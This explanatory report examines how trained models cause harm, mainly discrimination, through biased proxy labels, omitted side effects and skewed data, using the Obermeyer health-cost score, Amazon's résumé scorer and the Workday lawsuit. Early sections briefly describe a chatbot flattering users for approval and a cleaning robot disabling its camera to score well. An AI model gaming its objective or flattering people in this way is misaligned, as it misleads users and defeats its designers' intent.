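# Dangerous Solutions from Machine Learning Systems in Real Applications: Discrimination and Other Harms

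## What a dangerous solution is and how training can produce one

Machine learning builds computer systems from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay gives a learning algorithm the records of past borrowers, and the algorithm returns a rule for scoring new ones. The designers choose a numerical score, called the objective function, and training searches for a model or decision rule that makes this score as high as possible, or as low as possible if it measures error. The model or rule that training returns is the solution. A dangerous solution does well on the objective function, or was selected because it appeared to, but harms people when it is used, even if nobody intended the harm.

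The harms are of several kinds. A scoring system can deny people medical help, credit or work, and it can put innocent people under suspicion of fraud or crime. A faulty clinical model endangers patients. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) lists late cancer diagnoses, financial loss and death among the possible results of bad machine learning. A chatbot that earns its training score from users' approval may flatter or mislead them, and a system with access to computer networks may attack third parties that have nothing to do with its task. For harms to groups, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a distinction from earlier work between allocative harm, which is withholding opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harm, which is demeaning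 the group's identity. A search engine does representational harm, for example, when it shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names.

### Training as a search

Thomas and colleagues describe nearly all of machine learning as one kind of search. The designer fixes a set of candidate solutions, written Θ: all the straight lines that could turn an entrance-exam mark into a predicted university grade, say, or all the neural networks of a given shape. The objective function f gives each candidate θ a score, and the algorithm looks for a candidate with the highest one:

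θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ

For predicted grades, a common choice of f is the negative of the mean squared error. If a student has exam mark X and later earns grade Y, the error is the gap between the prediction θ(X) and Y. Squaring makes large gaps count for more, and the average, written E, runs over every student the system might ever meet:

f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²]

No one can compute that average, since most of those students have not sat the exam yet. What the algorithm has is the records of m past students, and it works with their average instead:

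f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Training therefore returns the candidate with the best estimated score, which may not have the best true score. A high estimate may be partly luck, because the candidate happens to fit the m people in the file. Developers guard against this by holding back some records and scoring the finished solution on them. This check works for future people who resemble those in the records, but it doesn't show how the solution will perform for anyone else.

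A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, here the grade yᵢ. Labels come from existing records, which often contain only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests as a proxy for crimes and prescribed pain medication as a proxy for a patient's pain. The formula is the same whether yᵢ is a proxy or the quantity that matters, so a model that predicts arrests well gets a high score even where police patrol one neighbourhood far more heavily than another.

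Training does not constrain behaviour that f does not measure. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how much models can differ as a result. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, and compared them under conditions that the usual test does not cover. Fifty image classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the usual test, averaging about 76 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

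The same thing happened with medical models. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the camera types in their training data but differed on a camera type that was not in that data. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. Chance could explain most of that variation, except for skin type IV, and the authors call the result exploratory. All of these tests used stored images and involved no harm to patients, but they show that a developer who looks only at the standard score cannot tell which of the ten models training has produced.

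An objective that doesn't mention groups does not prevent a model from treating them differently. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language overview of the work by Thomas and colleagues, describes three standard algorithms that learned to predict grades from the entrance exams of 43,303 students. Although the algorithms aimed only for accuracy, their average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, in the men's favour. The records were real, but this was an experiment, not an admissions system in use.

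### Three sources of harm

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents in machine learning by the place where the design went wrong. A slight rearrangement of their scheme gives three sources of harm: the objective function measures the wrong thing; it measures the right thing and omits a side effect; or the objective is sound and the estimate of it from data is wrong. (The original scheme files both mistakes in the objective under one heading, and it adds the case of an objective that is right but too expensive to check often.)

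A better algorithm does not prevent harm when the objective measures the wrong thing. Amodei and colleagues write that such harm occurs "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In their running example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot is scored on seeing no mess, so it can score well by disabling its own camera. Mistakes with labels are probably more common. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who wants to predict which job candidates are suitable and uses the ratings of human assessors as the label. The model rates women low, and it still does after he collects many more records of women, because the assessors' ratings were a poor measure of ability. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) restates the computer scientist Stuart Russell's broader doubt that any objective a person writes down fully captures what people want.

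Omitting a side effect is a different mistake, because the designer does want what the objective measures but has left out other things that matter. For example, a robot may be scored only on moving a box across a room, so it loses no points for breaking a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things that people would not want damaged.

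Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a simplified world in which a person values several attributes but a machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so more of one means less of another. They proved that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so that state could not be final.

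Their example is a content feed whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually drops below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes.

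This result is a theorem, not a measurement, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. Many things people value do not compete for one pool of resources, and real training usually stops well short of the limit. Unmeasured behaviour varied haphazardly from one model to the next in the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical setting it always gets worse, because making it worse raises the score. A designer who foresees the side effect can add a penalty for it to the objective, though the right size of penalty is hard to find. Seldonian algorithms instead test a solution against a stated limit on harm before returning it.

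The remaining source of harm is a bad estimate, which can result from too little data or from data that describe the wrong people. Distribution shift is a difference between the population a system was trained or tested on and the one it is used on. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures used to train many image classifiers. About 45 per cent of the pictures came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from India and Pakistan.

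If the test data has the same gap as the training data, testing may not reveal the problem. Women with dark skin appeared in 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two common benchmarks for face analysis, so a commercial system could fail badly on these women and lose little of its overall score.

It is important to know which source is causing the problem, because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag compare their hiring engineer with a colleague whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. The colleague also collects more pictures of women, and this works because her labels were right and her only problem was too little data. Real systems are seldom this simple, and one system can have several of these faults at once.

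### Comparing groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

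American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer treats an applicant worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Most discrimination from trained models falls under disparate impact, because developers seldom intend to exclude anyone.

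Finding out whether a model puts a group at a disadvantage requires counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender tests a model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, whose repayment history the lender already knows. The model flags the borrowers it predicts will default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 20 | 10 |
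| Not flagged, but defaulted | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, and repaid | 40 | 60 |
| All borrowers | 100 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. The model flagged 20 of the 60 people who repaid in group A (33 per cent) and 10 of the 70 in group B (14 per cent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. The model missed 10 of the 40 defaulters in group A (25 per cent) and 15 of the 30 in group B (50 per cent). Both differences disadvantage group A, because the model flags a larger share of its reliable borrowers and misses a smaller share of its defaulters.

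The same counts can be used to check calibration. A system is calibrated when a given score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. This model has two scores, flagged and not flagged. Among flagged borrowers, 60 per cent defaulted in both group A (30 of 50) and group B (15 of 25). Among the rest, 20 per cent defaulted in each group, so by this measure the model treats the groups alike.

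Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require only that the system pick the same share of each group, whatever happened afterwards. Here the lender would approve 50 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B, so the model fails this test.

The same set of counts has now supported three complaints and one finding of no problem, and we cannot use arithmetic to determine which of them should decide the matter. People on different sides of a decision also care about different errors. Suresh and Guttag observe that police officers may want a low false negative rate, to avoid missing anyone dangerous, while the communities they police may want a low false positive rate.

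### Why discrimination is the best documented harm

Discrimination is easier to count than most other harms, because anyone with a list of decisions, outcomes and group memberships can fill in a table like the one above. To show that a model injured a patient, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without the model, and a user misled by a chatbot may never find out. There is so much evidence of discrimination partly because it is easy to measure, so the amount of evidence does not prove that discrimination is the most common or the worst harm.

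Another reason is that the law gives people grounds to look for discrimination. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (2026) sets out the usual test for disparate impact in American employment cases. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. These arguments rely on statistics, so employers have a reason to keep them.

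In the United States this pressure is easing. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation, though the rule still bars lenders from deliberately using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected attribute. The Education Department made a similar change for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 28 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring.

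None of these steps repeals a statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the disparate impact provisions of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026). Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) stresses that the credit rule also leaves housing law and state law unchanged.

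The EEOC also plans to drop the requirement that employers keep data for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and this less conspicuous change may matter more for evidence of discrimination. Together with the planned end of a yearly workforce report, it could remove the main federal mandate to collect applicants' demographic data, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Some state and local requirements would remain. Elsewhere, an applicant who suspected a hiring model of discrimination could still bring a claim, but the employer might not have kept the counts needed to prove it.

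## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that it underrated the needs of Black patients because it predicted how much a patient would cost rather than how ill the patient would be. Outside researchers can seldom examine such an algorithm, because its developer usually keeps the training data and objective function private. In this case, the researchers obtained the algorithm's scores, the data behind them, and the patients' later medical records through a large academic hospital.

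The extra care, called high-risk care management, gives patients with complex health needs a team of dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. Ideally, hospitals would offer them to the patients who would benefit most, but that would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

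The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received more information about them and considered whether the programme would help.

### Sicker at the same score

The study covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. About 71 per cent had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves older people.

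To judge the score, the researchers needed a measure of illness that did not depend on spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions from the diagnoses in the hospital's electronic records. They also used laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood pressure and HbA1c, a blood test that shows how well a patient's diabetes is controlled. They then checked the score's calibration by comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were.

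Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher and their HbA1c 0.6 points higher. According to the paper, gaps of that size imply differences in death rates of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively. These estimates are based on other studies of the link between the measurements and mortality, not on a count of deaths at the hospital.

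The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

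### How one spending cut-off demands more illness

The model's inputs were a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem with this label. Two groups of 1,000 people are equally ill, but the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $1,600 on group B. The programme accepts everyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000.

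| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per condition | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Conditions needed to reach $8,000 | 4 | 5 |
| People with exactly four conditions | 40 | 40 |
| People with five or more conditions | 30 | 30 |
| People accepted | 70 | 30 |

Forty people in group B miss out although they are as ill as forty people in group A who get in. A 20 per cent gap in spending takes away more than half of group B's places, because many of the people ill enough to qualify are only just ill enough. The predictions are correct, because everyone predicted to cost $8,000 does cost $8,000. The model can produce this result without data on group membership, since last year's bills already reflect how much the system spends on each person.

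The hospital's data showed the same pattern. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score therefore predicted cost about equally well for both groups, and a developer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Even a guarantee of equal accuracy would not have helped, because it would have applied to predictions of cost rather than illness.

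The problem was also hard to see in average costs, because Black patients cost more than White patients overall, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but were also considerably sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Among those with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of cause. Poverty makes care harder to reach, for instance when patients have no transport or cannot leave work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients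 assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their own study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

### Changing the label

Label bias is a systematic difference between the label and the outcome that matters. It doesn't have to differ between groups, and some medical models have endangered patients of every group because their labels reflected what doctors had done. In this case the bias differed by race, and it came from using cost as the label, a choice that many competent people had made.

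Cost has advantages as a label. Claims data include it for every patient, and Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), that it efficiently summarises someone's needs. The programmes also exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. The argument against cost is that care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A patient can be expensive for reasons the programme will not change.

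To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, on two thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. None used race. They tested the models on the remaining third of the data and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

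| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of the top group under the illness model, nearly double their share under the cost model. This is still well below the 46.5 per cent in the simulated swaps, which used the illnesses patients turned out to have, something a model can only predict. The patients the illness model selected accounted for less of the total spending than those the cost model selected, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is the part a programme could hope to reduce.

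Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, but they corrected for the bad score only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, enrolling the same number from each band, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing those predicted to have the most health conditions within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. The last two figures come from simulations, which leave out administrative reasons for enrolling or refusing someone.

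The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. By the developer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. In tests on stored data, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. The researchers, who were working with the developer without pay, wrote in 2019 that they hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

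*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AEquity for finding bad labels before developers build anything on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. The method measures how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and uses this to estimate how much data a model would need to learn about a given group. If the estimates for two groups with the same label differ widely, the label may apply to different kinds of people in each group.

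A test of AEquity on the health-cost example used data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the estimates of how much data each group needed differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so the test found no clear difference. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under all three labels, but least for chronic conditions.

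AEquity gave the right answer from a small sample, but in a case where the answer was already known. Two groups can also be equally easy for a model to learn about without being equally ill. A developer can use AEquity to flag a possible problem with a label, but someone still has to measure health to check whether the problem is real.

### When more variables make a model worse

Developers often give a model every variable they have, expecting the useful ones to improve its predictions and the rest to have little effect. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that when the label is a biased proxy for the outcome that matters, adding a variable can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of that outcome.

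Their main example is a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they break the law. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to get the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that knows the neighbourhood will predict arrests better, but a judge who reads its score as a risk of crime will rank the two people the wrong way round.

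The theorem behind this compares a small model, which uses the variables X, with a larger one that also uses Z. Both predict the proxy Y′, and the question is which comes closer to the true outcome Y. Write Ŷ_X for the small model's prediction and Ŷ_XZ for the larger model's. The difference between their mean squared errors is

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = V − 2C

V = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]

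C = E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

V is how much Z reduces uncertainty about the proxy, and it is never negative. C measures whether the larger model's predictions rise and fall with the true outcome among people with the same X. If the proxy is the true outcome, C equals V, so the difference is −V and the extra variable can only help. With a biased label, C may be much smaller than V. The larger model is worse whenever C is less than half of V. If C is zero or negative, any change Z makes to the predictions makes them worse on average.

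Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team, which imitates the statistical patterns of the original data while protecting patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger used 150 variables, including demographics and past spending, and the smaller used only the 128 that described current health. They then checked how many of the patients chosen by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily patients get care, which does not indicate how much care they need.

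C depends on the true outcome, which developers usually lack in practice. For the arrest example, the authors had real records of 25,918 felony cases from a large US county but had to simulate who would offend again. The smaller model performed better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. The larger model performed better when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the opposite direction. Arrest records alone cannot show which assumption is right. The authors recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to choose its variables.

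### How far the evidence from one hospital reaches

The main study covered insured patients at one academic hospital. It compared only Black and White patients, so it could not show how the score treated other groups. The rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent depends on that hospital's patients and its cut-off, so it would be a mistake to apply these figures to the 200 million people whom similar tools score.

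The developer's replication is the best evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital, since it used national data and the developer had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It found that Black patients were sicker than others with the same score across a large insured population. It does not show how many programme places they lost as a result, because that depends on how each hospital used the score. Later work by Zanger-Tishler's and Gulamali's teams uses the same example and does not add enrolment decisions from a second hospital.

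A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients see doctors less often for the same illness, the count will miss more of their conditions, and the true gap in health may be larger than the one in the study. The blood tests and blood pressure readings showed a gap in the same direction and depend less on a doctor's judgement, but patients still had to come in for them.

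The study measured a lost opportunity for care, which is an allocative harm. It did not follow people who missed out on a place in the programmes to see whether their health suffered, and it relied on earlier research for the view that the programmes help patients.

### Regulators and vendors since 2019

The study did not name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, New York's health commissioner and the head of its Department of Financial Services wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The regulators called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance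 regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019). They based this allegation on the study, and it was not a court finding.

Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment when Scientific American asked them about the study's results. It remains unclear whether the revised label reached the commercial product.

New York acted again in July 2024 with a circular that requires insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination. If a test shows a disproportionate effect on a group, insurers must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* (2024). But the circular covers underwriting and pricing, so it does not apply to a score that selects patients for extra care. In January 2025, California's Attorney General issued guidance that calls for licensed physicians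 to supervise AI systems that affect medical decisions, as PPC Land reported in *California requires licensed physicians to supervise AI use in healthcare* (2025). Supervision alone will probably not do much, because the enrolment figures from the Obermeyer study show that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

The most relevant federal rule dates from May 2024 and implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits health-care providers and certain other organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Crowell & Moring note in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that the definition is broad enough to include a paper flowchart for sorting patients. A score that prompts doctors to consider someone for a programme seems to fit it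 too. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, and the section on decision support tools is not among them. In a June 2026 press release, the Department of Health and Human Services said that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against race discrimination.

Hospitals are about to lose a source of information that could help them comply. An earlier federal rule required developers of certified health software to provide details of their decision support tools by the end of 2024. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these details included a tool's output, intended use and training data, and whether it used demographic data. A hospital that read these details could have noticed that a score for health needs actually predicted spending.

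On 28 October 2026 the federal office that certifies health software published a rule that removes these disclosure requirements, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. The American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, medical device regulation and discrimination law, as National Law Review notes in *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). But a hospital that wants to know which label a score predicts may have to negotiate for that information.

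## Screening job applicants: Amazon, Workday and language models

Researchers could replace cost with a count of illnesses in the health-care score because the hospital had recorded both. Employers rarely have that option, because they find out how well people work only after hiring them and never learn which rejected applicants would have done the job well. They do have a large record of their own decisions, and a model trained on those decisions learns to predict what the employer would have done.

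### Amazon's résumé scorer

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described the project for Reuters, relying on five anonymous sources who knew about it. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

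By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system did not rate men and women alike for software development and other technical jobs. It gave lower ratings to résumés that included the word "women's", for example in the name of a chess club, and to those of graduates from two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as the ability to write particular kinds of code. Such skills do not help a model tell candidates apart, so differences in style and background could have more influence on the ratings.

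Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still have sorted candidates in some other discriminatory way. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides being biased against women, the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that seemed almost random.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not elaborate. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. The report gives no count of women who lost an interview or a job because of the tool, so the case is better evidence of how a hiring model can go wrong than of how much harm this one did.

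### How a model learns to repeat past decisions

Reuters did not report which label Amazon's models learned to predict. The models may have scored each new résumé by its similarity to those already on file. Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool of this kind is almost certain to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce. This can happen even if no recruiter treated a woman unfairly. If most of the résumés on file come from men, one that lists a women's college will look unusual and score lower.

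Alternatively, the label may have recorded whether Amazon hired the applicant. A shortage of women in the records would then do less harm by itself, because the model would compare hiring rates rather than numbers of people. The harm would come from past unequal treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 men and 100 women with the right qualifications applied for a technical job. Recruiters hired 160 of the men (40 per cent) and 20 of the women (20 per cent). They ignored the wording of the résumés, and the model has no data on the applicants' sex.

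| Résumé contains | Men | Women | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "women's" | 0 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No such word | 400 | 50 | 170 | 38% |
| A women's college | 0 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Another college | 400 | 70 | 174 | 37% |
| The verb "executed" | 240 | 20 | 100 | 38% |
| No such verb | 160 | 80 | 80 | 33% |

Among these equally qualified people, the word "women's" is associated with a hiring rate of 20 per cent instead of 38, so a model that predicts hiring will give a lower rating to applicants who use it. If the developers delete the word, the college still identifies some of the women. If they delete the college too, the verb remains as a weak signal of sex, and a model with 50,000 terms can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Amazon's edits removed the signals that someone had noticed, but did not change why such signals improved the model's predictions.

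Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the fault, because those records contain decisions by the same recruiters. In the example, a model that marks women down predicts the recruiters' decisions more accurately than one that doesn't. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same problem with arrests and medical costs.

Performance ratings might be a better label, but an employer has them only for the people it hired. A manager who undervalues women may also give them low ratings, like the assessors in Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring company. An employer could hire some applicants whom the model would reject and see how they do, but this costs money and takes years.

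Résumés also contain proxies for other protected attributes. A graduation year indicates age, and a degree from a historically Black college usually indicates race. A gap in employment may reflect an illness. All three have come up in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a reader can infer his race, sex and approximate age. He also alleges that the personality tests some employers required are likely to screen out people with depression and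 anxiety. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs contend that these tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic for different employers. If so, the tools could spread the mistakes in the example above from one employer to many.

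Workday first argued that federal discrimination law did not apply to it because it sold software and was not Mobley's prospective employer. The judge, Lin (2024), rejected this argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated such tasks to Workday.

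Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool knowing it screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor's customers do not know this, so they do not intend to discriminate. If the vendor could not be their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin did not find that Workday had done anything like this, and she dismissed the claim that it intended its tools to discriminate. She also dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that it finds workers for employers. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

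On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action for age discrimination, which lets people in a similar position join a single lawsuit. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and did not receive an employment recommendation. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiffs will eventually have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparate impact on older applicants.

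Lin reasoned that evidence about one screening system could settle these points for everyone, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday replied that its software does not recommend anyone, but Lin found this hard to reconcile with the company's own description of the skills scores. The plaintiffs needed to show little more than a plausible case at this stage, and the order's only immediate effect was to have potential members notified of the lawsuit. A Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the order was a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relied on allegations.

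In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In the same order she dismissed some of the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to correct them.

Lin let the corrected claims proceed on 22 June 2026, in a ruling that Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The California claims could proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and operates its tools from its headquarters there. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked for permission to add it.

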